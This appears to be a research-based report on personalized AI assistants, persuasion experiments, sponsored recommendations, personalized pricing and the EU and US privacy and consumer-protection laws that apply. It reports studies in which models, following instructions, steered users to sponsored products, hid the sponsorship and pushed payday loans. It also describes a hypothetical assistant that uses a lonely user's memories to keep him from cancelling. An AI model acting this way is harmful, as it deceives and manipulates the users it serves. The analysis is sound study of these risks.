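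With a neutral tone, this tailoring made the assistant less persuasive, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. A warm tone with praise and emojis reduced persuasion by a similar amount when used without tailoring, but the two together did about as well as the plain version. The researchers suggest that the analogies diluted the arguments, since they made answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget. The assistant also announced that it was drawing on the person's background, which a more skillful persuader would probably not do. In every version, 54% to 60% of the people who had first approved the budget later rejected it. Even an assistant that knew nothing about them changed most of their decisions, though they had no prior opinion and nothing at stake.

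The study that comes closest to testing real memory is from Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an AI model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model was given summaries of the earlier conversations for one group, a profile based on a long survey for another, and no information about the user for a third. People felt closer to the model as the week went on, but the increase was no larger in the personalized groups.

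After the first conversation, both personalized groups were less inclined to follow the model's advice than the third group. The memory group's model had nothing to remember yet, so its instructions to personalize may have put people off. On the last day, participants judged the model's suggestions for using a household item, some of which were impossible. The memory group accepted no more of the impossible suggestions, but about half a suggestion more of the plausible ones. That second result came from one of many exploratory comparisons, so it may not replicate. The rate at which the memory group revealed personal details also grew faster, and in a commercial product those details would add to the profile.

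Five days is still far less than a year of conversations. In the study by Dash and colleagues, ChatGPT had stored one user's fear of failure over career decisions, and six demographic facts don't include anything like that. A long record could reveal which reasons a person finds convincing and when she is least likely to question them. But Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models people's own reasons for their opinions, which should be more useful than their age or gender, and it helped very little. Results about politics may not apply to shopping and personal advice, because the right running shoe depends on who is asking in a way that the merits of a tax policy don't.

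### When the assistant has something to sell

Salvi also led two shopping experiments, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalog of about 5,500. Some used a search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly picked one in five of the displayed books to be "sponsored", so people choosing blindly would have taken a sponsored book 20% of the time.

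| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Average accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

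Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference to how many people chose a sponsored book unless the chatbot was instructed to sell. When it was, the labels lowered the share who chose one by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Talking down the other books predicted whether people chose a sponsored book better than praising the sponsored ones did. The chatbots added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly, and a flat description gives readers no reason to suspect an advertiser.

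It is less clear that the readers were worse off. When Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 instead of the book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. This was a net loss of roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book, so most stood by their choice. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were on average as good as the rest. A company that sold recommendations to whoever paid most might promote worse products, and the harm would be greater if the product were a savings plan with high fees rather than a disappointing novel.

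These chatbots had no stored profiles, though they fit their pitches to what people said while shopping. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a chatbot inferred each user's demographics, interests and personality from up to 30 minutes of chat, then worked relevant products into its answers. Even with a disclosure, about half of the participants noticed no ads. People rated answers containing undisclosed ads as more credible and helpful than ordinary answers. However, none of the 179 participants saw untargeted ads, so the experiment can't show what effect the profile had.

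*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would recommend a worse deal. Each model acted as a travel assistant with two comparable flights to offer, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. The instructions encouraged but did not require the assistant to favor sponsors. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. In a second test, users asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. The models told no detectable lies about the flights, but when they mentioned a sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average.

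*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of cases, or up to 71% when a different model classified the same answers. When the researchers added one sentence to the user's message, asking for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, the rate fell to 1%.

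The request for the cheapest flight probably caused most of the reduction, since it alone cut the rate to 2.4%, although the paper's title credits the table. Asking for the cheapest option works better for two nearly identical flights than for books or therapists, where the cheapest is often not the best. The user also has to suspect that she needs to ask.

In a test of sales pitches, Maier and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o to promote payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high interest. Both models did so in all 100 conversations with a user who described money trouble. A person in that position is unlikely to ask how the loans compare with other options.

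Software that shops on a person's behalf may react to labels differently. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), an AI agent was less likely to choose a product marked as sponsored and much more likely to choose one with an "Overall Pick" badge. This makes disclosure more useful, but it also gives sellers a strong reason to seek the badge. Shopping assistants can help buyers too. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites research on a live online shop where an AI assistant increased sales and reduced returns, which suggests that customers got products that suited them.

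### Setting a price for each person

Personalized pricing means charging people different prices for the same product based on what the seller thinks each will pay. It differs from changing the price for everyone at once, as airlines do when a flight fills up.

Take two buyers who value a product at $60 and $100. The seller knows that such buyers are equally common but can't tell them apart, so it has to set one price. If each unit costs $10 to supply, a price of $60 sells two units for a profit of $100, and a price of $100 sells one for a profit of $90. The seller chooses $60. If each unit costs $30, the profits are $60 and $70, so it chooses $100. The switch comes at a cost of $20. A profile that reveals what each buyer would pay changes the results as follows:

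| Cost per unit | Pricing | $60 buyer | $100 buyer | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | One price of $60 | Buys, gains $0 | Buys, gains $40 | $100 |
| $10 | Set from the profile | Pays $60, gains $0 | Pays $100, gains $0 | $140 |
| $30 | One price of $100 | Doesn't buy | Buys, gains $0 | $70 |
| $30 | Set from the profile | Pays $60, gains $0 | Pays $100, gains $0 | $100 |

With the cheaper product, the profile only moves $40 from the second buyer to the seller, but with the more expensive one, it lets the seller serve a buyer who would otherwise have gone without. If the seller charged her $55 to be safe, she would be $5 better off and nobody would be worse off. Personalized pricing therefore hurts buyers most when a single price would have been low enough for everyone to buy.

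The profile doesn't have to be very accurate to raise profits. Suppose it identifies each buyer correctly 80% of the time, and the product costs the seller $10. The seller then makes an average profit of $82 from the $100 buyer, who sometimes gets the low price by mistake, and $40 from the $60 buyer, who walks away when the price is $100. The total is $122, compared with $100 from a single price. Using the profile is more profitable than a single price whenever the profile is right more than about 56% of the time.

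The scheme would fail if the buyers found a rival selling the same product for $50. An assistant could show them that offer or leave it out. It may also have more direct evidence of what they would pay than a shop gets from their browsing, because people state their budgets and deadlines when they ask for help.

The flight experiments come closest to this, but they involve steering people toward more expensive products, not charging people different prices for the same product. Wu and colleagues found that models recommended the expensive flight to users who sounded well-off 64.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% for users who sounded poorer. In the version Maier and colleagues describe, the sponsored flight cost about $750 more. If everyone followed the advice, the 15.5-point gap would mean that users who sounded well-off paid an average of $116 more than those who sounded poorer for a comparable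 trip.

The models seem to have responded to what users could afford rather than to what the travel site would earn. In tests by Maier and colleagues with a 1% commission, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight 15% of the time when the user's stated wealth was $500 and 93% of the time when it was $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 points. The model may have avoided recommending a flight that poorer users couldn't afford, but a seller trying to charge richer users more would want the same result.

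None of these experiments tested whether a seller changes its price after learning what an assistant has stored about someone. OpenAI's rule that advertisers don't receive chats or memories should prevent this with ordinary ChatGPT ads, though users may still reveal their budgets to a Sponsored Agent.

### From the laboratory to real products

Researchers have shown that a model instructed to persuade can do so with or without a profile. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) cites two reviews of earlier experiments in which AI models were about as persuasive as people. Small effects from personalization should therefore do little to reassure someone worried about AI persuasion in general. A profile may also be more useful to a company for deciding what to sell to whom, and when, than for wording the pitch. The persuasion experiments didn't test that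 use because they assigned the topic in advance.

The documented commercial use is narrower. Companies use conversations, and in some places stored information, to choose which ads to show. Choosing an ad this way does not change the assistant's own answer. In November 2024, Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* described Microsoft's plan for a Copilot ad feature that would use the whole conversation, not just the latest message.

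Assistants give opinions about products when asked for shopping advice. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real shopping questions to live assistants three times each. ChatGPT stated a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers where it recommended something, compared with 7% for Gemini. The researchers used logged-out sessions, so stored profiles played no part, and they did not show that any sponsor had influenced the recommendations. Answers also varied by chance. For 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on which assistant was asked, the assistant called something "the best" in some of its three answers but not in others. Anyone looking for paid favoritism would therefore need many answers to the same question.

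These studies don't show companies using assistants to hide paid recommendations in answers, time sales pitches to a user's distress or set prices based on stored memories of her. OpenAI says ads don't change ChatGPT's answers. But in the flight and e-book experiments, written instructions were enough to make ordinary models try to sell products, and users of a commercial assistant normally can't see its instructions.

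## What does data protection law require of assistant memory?

Users in Europe have legal rights over what an assistant's provider stores about them. Suppose a man in Lyon asks his assistant to plan his week and mentions that he sees a therapist for anxiety on Tuesdays. The assistant saves the entry "Is being treated for anxiety." The GDPR determines whether the company may keep the entry, what it may use it for, and what the man can require the company to do about it.

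### Why the entry gets extra protection

The entry is personal data because it belongs to the man's account, even though it doesn't contain his name. It would still be personal data if it were wrong. If the software analyzes his chats to estimate his health, interests or habits, it is also profiling him. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. Profiling is legal, but a company that does it must follow all the rules for personal data.

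Stricter rules apply to this entry because health information is special-category data. Article 9 prohibits companies from storing or otherwise processing such data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies.

Even if the man never mentions anxiety, the system could infer it from his questions about the side effects of sertraline, breathing exercises before meetings and how often people usually see a therapist. The EU Court of Justice considered a similar question in 2022, in case C-184/20. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. The Court held that publishing these names counted as processing special-category data because a partner's name, though not sensitive in itself, can reveal an official's sexual orientation.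 By the same reasoning, a company that infers anxiety from three questions is processing health data.

The Court went further in 2023 in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority. It held that Article 9 applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it. Article 9 therefore covers an inference that the man has anxiety even if the inference is false.

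The limits of this protection are less clear. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, the Court treated orders for medicines as health data even though the buyers might have been ordering for someone else. But if every possible inference counted, a request for a kosher recipe would be religious data, and a provider could hardly store anything without special permission.

### Which legal ground permits storing it?

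Any use of personal data needs one of six legal grounds, and three of them matter most for memory:

- **Contract:** the company needs the data to provide the service the person signed up for.
- **Legitimate interests:** the company has a lawful interest, needs the data to pursue it, and the person's own interests don't outweigh it.
- **Consent:** the person has freely agreed to a specific, clearly explained use.

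In the EU and the UK, Google cites contract as its legal basis for answering questions with Gemini, legitimate interests for using past conversations to make answers more relevant, and consent for "Memory". The last two uses seem to overlap, since Memory works by referring to past chats. The legal basis matters to users because they can withdraw consent at any time, but a company can sometimes refuse an objection to data use based on legitimate interests.

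Contract is a weak legal basis for assistant memory. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, the Court said the data must be objectively indispensable to the service. Personalized content might be useful to Facebook's users, but Meta could apparently run a social network without it. An assistant can also work without memory, as temporary chats show. A provider could reply that users who switch memory on have asked for this service, which is a good argument unless memory is on by default.

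For the anxiety entry, explicit consent is the only realistic option. Article 9 has no exception for contracts or legitimate interests. Its exception for information that a person has "manifestly made public" doesn't cover a private chat, and its exception for medical care requires a professional bound by secrecy.

A user who tells an assistant about his therapist has not explicitly agreed to let the company keep that information. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box isn't consent, so a memory setting that is on by default isn't either. Claude's practice of leaving health out of memory until the user opts in comes closer to what Article 9 of the GDPR requires. Under a strict reading of that article, an assistant would also need explicit consent before answering a question about someone's headache. Few people would want that, so the strict reading is hard to apply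 to assistants.

The entry might also be about his sister, if the assistant found her diagnosis in his email. Google cites legitimate interests for processing data about other people when a user's request requires it. But the Court held in the Meta case that Article 9 protects sensitive information about anyone, not just the user, and the man can't consent on his sister's behalf. She has a strong legal claim but will probably never learn that the entry exists.

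Even with consent, a company has to practice data minimization, which means keeping only what it needs for its stated purpose. To plan the man's week, the assistant needs to know that he is busy on Tuesdays from three to four, but not why. Minimization is hard to apply to memory because nobody knows in advance which details will be useful. But the Court set an outer limit for advertising in a 2024 case that the privacy activist Max Schrems brought against Meta, ruling that a company can't use everything it has collected about someone for targeted ads without any limit on time or type of data.

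### May the company reuse it for ads?

The GDPR's purpose limitation rule requires a company to collect data for specified purposes and not to reuse it in ways incompatible with them. Whether a new use is compatible depends on how closely it relates to the original purpose, what the person could expect, how sensitive the data is and the possible consequences. The man mentioned his therapist to get a schedule, so using the entry to show him an ad for a meditation app would fail on nearly every point. He could consent to that use, but he would have to do so explicitly, and agreeing to memory wouldn't be enough.

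The rules are looser for ordinary details, such as someone's plan to run a half-marathon, but a company still generally needs consent to build an advertising profile from them. In 2019, Germany's competition authority barred Meta from combining Facebook accounts with data from its other services and outside websites unless users agreed. When the dispute reached the Court of Justice, Meta argued that personalized ads paid for a free service. The Court ruled that users could not reasonably expect Meta to use their data for these ads without consent, so their interests outweighed Meta's.

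OpenAI's case would look weak if it argued that its own chats are different from data that Meta gathered outside Facebook. In October 2023, Europe's data protection authorities ordered a ban on Meta's use of contract or legitimate interests as legal grounds for behavioral advertising, and people probably expect a private conversation to influence ads even less than they expect a click on a page to.

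The Court still allows even a dominant company to obtain consent if people who refuse can use an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta responded by making Europeans choose between paying and accepting personalized ads. In 2024 the authorities advised that large platforms usually can't obtain valid consent if they offer only those two options, and suggested adding a free version with less intrusive ads. OpenAI's plans for Europe resemble that third option, since people who decline personalized ads will still get ChatGPT free, with contextual ads.

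### What can the man demand?

A European user can ask the company for a copy of their data. The right of access covers everything the company holds about them, including inferences, and the company normally has a month to respond. This is much broader than the list of memories in the user's settings. Jarin and colleagues found in an audit that assistants keep many details users can't see, and the right covers those too. If a downloadable file leaves out memory entries, the company must supply them another way.

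If his treatment ended in May, the entry is out of date, and he can have it corrected. Loomba and Leong point out that the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate, so a memory system that preserves old mistakes creates a legal problem as well as a technical one. People can use a form to ask Google to correct personal data in Gemini's responses, and those who have a memory summary can edit it.

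If a company relies on legitimate interests to process a user's data, the user can object for reasons related to their own situation, and the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Users don't need a reason to object to direct marketing, including any profiling for it, and the company can't refuse.

If he withdraws his consent, the company must generally delete the entry, though it can keep data it needs for a legal duty or a lawsuit. Copies are harder to remove. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it, but disconnects it from the account. A chat that names his employer and his therapist could still identify him. But the GDPR relaxes the duty to delete when a company can no longer tell whose data it has, so he might have to help Google find the chat before it must delete it.

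Deleting a memory entry is at least technically possible. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* notes that the right to object becomes largely theoretical once a company has trained a model on someone's data, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution. With memory, it is hard to check that the company has deleted everything, and ChatGPT's results in the audit give reason for doubt. The man cannot inspect the company's systems as a regulator can, so he can only wait to see whether the assistant mentions his anxiety again.

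### What regulators have done

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has brought the best-known cases. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, the first over generative AI under the GDPR, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The Garante had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal ground and did not tell users enough about doing so. It also faulted OpenAI for lacking age checks and for not notifying the regulator of a March 2023 data breach.

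The Court of Rome annulled the entire decision on March 18, 2026, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the court based its ruling on which country's regulator was in charge. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main EU base in one country deals mainly with that country's regulator. The Irish regulator recognized OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as its EU base in February 2024, nine months before the Garante adopted its decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish OpenAI for what it had done before that recognition. The court ruled that the Garante should have handed the case to the Irish regulator, as other national authorities had done.

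ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. But more than three and a half years after the breach, the Italian case has produced no ruling on whether OpenAI violated the GDPR. The decision means that a company can move an investigation to another country by setting up a base there before the investigation ends.

In February 2023, the Garante also ordered Luka, the US company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. In April 2025, it fined Luka €5 million for lacking a valid legal ground, informing users poorly and failing to check their ages. It is unclear whether Luka has challenged the fine. The argument that worked for OpenAI would help Luka only if Luka had a recognized base in the EU.

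Britain kept most of the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU, but its regulator was gentler with Snapchat's chatbot, My AI. In October 2023, the regulator provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks to users' privacy, especially children's. It closed the case in May 2024, after Snap carried out a more thorough assessment.

None of these cases tested memory. A ruling on whether an assistant may keep health information by default would affect the whole industry, and would most likely come from Ireland, where OpenAI, Google and Meta have their EU bases.

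### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. These changes are not yet law. The member states agreed on a negotiating position on October 21, 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February. The final text could look quite different, since members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). (noyb is the campaign group that Schrems founded.)

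The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data. Europe's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), strongly urged lawmakers not to adopt this change, and the Council, which represents the member states, decided to keep the current definition. However, it added a rule for pseudonymized data, from which a company has removed names and other direct identifiers. Such data would no longer count as personal for an outside company that can't identify the people in it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that contractors working on a company's behalf would remain covered. The law would therefore still protect the man's chats when Google's contractors review them, but perhaps not if an unrelated company received them without his name.

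The Council's most disputed change is a new Article 88bis, which states that companies may process personal data on the basis of legitimate interests when they develop or operate an AI system. The Council had opposed such an article in April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. "Operate" could well include using memory to answer questions, so providers would have a stronger argument for remembering ordinary details without consent.

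Supporters say the change would only confirm what regulators already accept. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* argues that legal uncertainty discourages investment and exposes European businesses to a risk their foreign competitors don't face. In noyb's *EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026), Schrems objects that the profits of AI companies would typically override people's right to privacy. noyb reads the change as making almost any use of data for AI automatically lawful.

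Cornelißen disagrees, because the article refers to the existing rule on legitimate interests, which requires companies to weigh their interests against the individual's. This reading follows the wording more closely, but a regulator would still find it harder to rule against a company whose activity the law lists as an example of a legitimate interest. OpenAI already uses a language model to select ads, so it could argue that personalized advertising is part of operating an AI system. The Court of Justice would then have to decide how much of its ruling against Meta still applied.

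The new exception for special-category data is narrower. According to Cornelißen, it covers only sensitive information that ends up in AI data incidentally. A company that finds such information has to delete it or, if that isn't technically possible, keep it out of the system's answers and away from third parties. An entry that an assistant saves for later use is hardly incidental, so the company would probably still need the man's explicit consent to remember his anxiety. In a draft from May, the exception also left out anything collected through users' prompts, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

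The Council also wants to change the rules on cookie banners. Websites would have to let people refuse with one click and then wait at least four months before asking again. They could measure the performance of contextual ads without consent, as long as they didn't profile people or use data from other sites. OpenAI's pixel would probably still need consent, so this change would slightly favor contextual ads over personalized ones.

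*New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Council wants to make it easier for organizations to deal with "unfounded or excessive" requests. If companies could dismiss requests made for research as excessive, studies of assistant memory that use donated data, like the one by Dash and colleagues, would become much more difficult.

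### The United States and South Korea

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Its main health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to doctors, hospitals and insurers, but not to an ordinary chatbot when a user mentions their anxiety. State laws fill some of the gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, protects both the health information people give a company and what the company infers about their health.

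The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) is the most important state law for assistants. Loomba and Leong note that it treats inferences a company uses to profile someone as personal information. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people can demand to see such inferences, though companies don't have to reveal trade secrets. The right to delete is narrower because it covers only information a company collected from the person. That clearly includes a chat, but may not include conclusions the company drew from it.

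Californians can also opt out of the sale of their data and of "sharing" it for ads based on their activity across different businesses. An assistant's provider may still be able to use their chats with the assistant to choose ads on its own service. California's newer system for sending one deletion request to many companies doesn't help either, because it covers data brokers, which have no direct relationship with the people whose data they sell.

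| What the user wants | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| To see inferences | Covered by the right of access | Covered, except for trade secrets |
| To correct an entry | Yes | Yes |
| To delete an inference | Usually | Uncertain |
| To keep health information out of memory | Company needs explicit consent first | User can restrict some uses afterward |
| To avoid personalized ads based on the assistant's own chats | Company generally needs consent first | Opt-out from sharing may not apply |

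California has also adopted rules on automated decisions, which companies must follow from January 1, 2027. They require notice and, in many cases, a way to opt out when software fully or largely replaces human judgment in decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs or health care. Earlier drafts also covered behavioral advertising, but the final rules exclude it. The rules could therefore apply to an employer that used the man's profile to reject his job application, but not to a company that used it to choose his ads. The GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions also apply only when the effects are legal or similarly significant.

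South Korea's privacy law is closer to Europe's. It requires separate consent for sensitive information, and the country's regulator has enforced this against advertising companies. In 2024 the regulator fined Meta 21.6 billion won for collecting information about religion, political views and same-sex marriage from about 980,000 users and letting advertisers use it. OpenAI left South Korea out when it first released memory to subscribers, and Meta's policy of using AI chats for ads still exempts the country. The law is a plausible reason for both decisions, though OpenAI has since launched memory and ads there.

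### What companies can do with consent

Suppose the company asks the man, on separate, clear screens, whether his assistant may remember health information to personalize its answers and whether it may use that information for ads. He can refuse either and keep the service, but he accepts both. If the screens explain the uses properly, this is probably valid consent under the GDPR. The company could then do much of what privacy campaigners object to, though it would still have to limit what it keeps and let him withdraw his consent.

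A user's consent is only as good as his understanding of what he has agreed to. He can't make an informed choice about a memory he doesn't know exists. Even if he understands how the memory works, he can't predict what the system will infer from the next three years of his chats. Regulators can require companies to explain memory more clearly, but companies can't describe inferences they haven't yet made.

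Data protection law also does little about an assistant that stores only accurate, ordinary facts with the user's permission, then uses them to keep him talking late into the night. He can delete the facts or switch memory off, but he first has to notice how the assistant is using them.

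## Which laws limit manipulation by personalized assistants?

Laws against manipulation apply even when a company has collected all its data about a user lawfully. Suppose the man in Lyon gets divorced and starts talking to his assistant most evenings, on a €20-a-month plan. When he tries to cancel, the assistant says it will miss their talks, reminds him that he once called Sundays unbearable, and asks who he will talk to this weekend. He keeps the subscription. Companion apps already respond to some goodbyes with similar appeals, though nobody has shown that they use long-term memory to do so.

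### The AI Act's bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2, 2025. Regulators can fine a company that breaks a ban up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* recommend reading the bans narrowly, partly because the fines are so high. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could disagree with them.

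Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation. Its first condition is that someone has put the AI system on the market or into use, which is true of any commercial assistant. The remaining conditions concern the technique, its effect on behavior and the resulting harm.

The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The man can read the message, so it isn't subliminal. Under the guidelines, manipulative techniques typically exploit psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances that make people easier to influence, and one example is a persuasive message tailored to someone's personal data. This message exploits the man's loneliness, which has little to do with whether the subscription is worth €20. Telling him that the assistant will miss him may also be deceptive, since the company has no good evidence that it will.

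A system can be "purposefully" manipulative even if nobody at the company intended the manipulation. The guidelines mention that a system can learn it from human feedback. The company has a defense if the behavior was incidental and it took suitable steps to prevent serious harm. That defense would be hard to make if the company had tested several cancellation messages and kept this one because more people stayed.

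The technique must also materially distort behavior, meaning that it appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A regulator only has to show that this effect is likely. Regulators normally consider an average member of the targeted group, but under the guidelines they can consider one particular person when the manipulation is highly personalized. This makes the effect easier to show here, because a remark about Sundays would mean nothing to most people.

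The company's own tests could provide much of the evidence. Suppose 20,000 people try to cancel, and the company shows half of them a personal appeal and the other half an ordinary confirmation page. If 3,000 people stay in the first group and 2,000 in the second, the appeal changed about 1,000 decisions. A discount might have changed just as many, though, so the regulator would still have to show that the appeal impaired people's judgment.

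Significant harm is the hardest element to prove. Each of those 1,000 people loses €20 a month, and although the number of people affected is relevant under the guidelines, the effect on each person must also be significant. Psychological harm is a more promising argument. The guidelines give the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behavior and may lead to suicidal behavior. Harm that hasn't happened yet counts if it is reasonably likely. But the regulator needs a plausible link between the message, the man's decision to stay and serious harm. Studies have found that heavy chatbot users are lonelier, but they could not establish that the chatbots were the cause. This one message would probably not break the ban unless the man showed signs of becoming seriously dependent or unwell.

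Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban requires material distortion of a person's behavior and significant harm, but not proof that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The European Commission's guidelines explicitly exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it, though exploiting it may still violate Article 5(1)(a). Article 5(1)(b) could apply if an assistant exploited a user's long-term anxiety disorder, which may count as a disability, or the money fears of a user who had lost his job, since temporary unemployment can count as a specific economic situation.

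Many commercial practices fall outside these bans. Law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, says companions designed to increase engagement without manipulation or deception are unlikely to cause significant harm. Personalized ads are not inherently manipulative if they comply with other laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the threshold for both bans is high and partly subjective. European consumer organization BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) calls the Act's safeguards against manipulation and dependency "feeble".

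Since August 2026, the AI Act has also required providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. This doesn't help the man in Lyon, who already knows he is talking to software. The Act doesn't require the assistant to tell him that it used his past conversations to choose its words.

### EU consumer law and the Digital Services Act

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fits his case better because it doesn't require significant harm. It bans aggressive practices, including undue influence that leads a consumer to make a decision he wouldn't otherwise have made, such as keeping a subscription. Courts consider whether the company knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment, and whether it imposed disproportionate barriers to ending the contract.

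A recent divorce could qualify as such a misfortune, and the assistant's memory would be evidence that the company knew about it. The company could reply that none of its employees knew, and that storing a fact in a database doesn't amount to knowing it. But then any company could escape the rule by automating its sales, so a court might well reject that argument.

The directive also requires companies to disclose when someone has paid for a higher place in search results. This would probably cover an assistant that recommends a sponsored hotel when a user asks where to stay. Separate EU rules require online sellers to tell consumers when they have used automation to personalize a price.

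The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers much less of what assistants do. Article 25 bans manipulative interfaces, Article 26(3) bans ads that use profiling based on special-category data, and Article 28(2) bans ads to minors based on profiling. These rules apply only to online platforms such as Facebook, which make users' content available to the public, so they don't cover a private conversation with ChatGPT. Even on platforms, Article 25 doesn't apply to practices that the directive or the GDPR already covers, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

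However, ChatGPT's search feature could count as a search engine. The Commission can designate a "very large online search engine" once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI has reported about 120 million for this feature. In May 2026 the campaign group CCDH (2026) was still urging the EU to designate large standalone chatbots this way. Designation would require OpenAI to assess and reduce serious risks to users' mental well-being and to publish an archive of its ads. The three bans still would not apply to ChatGPT, because they cover platforms rather than search engines.

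### What the EU has proposed

On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would close much of this gap. Neither the European Parliament nor the Council has taken a position yet. The proposal would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 10 would ban manipulative interfaces for any business that deals with consumers online, not just platforms. Article 12 would ban the same businesses from running ads that use special-category data or target minors through profiling. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

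*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out two clarifications in the proposed Act that would matter for assistants. The proposal treats continuing to use a service as a decision that consumer law protects, so the law could help someone whose free assistant keeps them talking late into the night. It also recognizes that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, which fits a user going through a divorce much better than the three categories in Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act do.

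The proposal is weaker in other ways. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a general ban on personalized ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 doesn't contain one. Article 13 would ban harmful personalized pricing only if the seller knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the proposal would also add an off switch for addictive features. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) objects that it leaves too much responsibility with users.

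The Commission's KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, is stricter. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that it would cover companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers could not simulate relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency. By default, their chatbots could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where necessary for safety. It would thus restrict memory itself, whereas the AI Act and the Digital Fairness Act restrict what companies do with it.

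### The Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. OpenAI promises that advertisers cannot influence ChatGPT's answers, so the FTC could act if OpenAI secretly let them.

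A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Under the FTC's policy, a small loss to many people can be substantial, but emotional harm ordinarily isn't enough. If the man lived in Denver, the FTC's best argument would be the money he and others had lost. Under the AI Act, the psychological harm is the better argument because the money is too little to matter.

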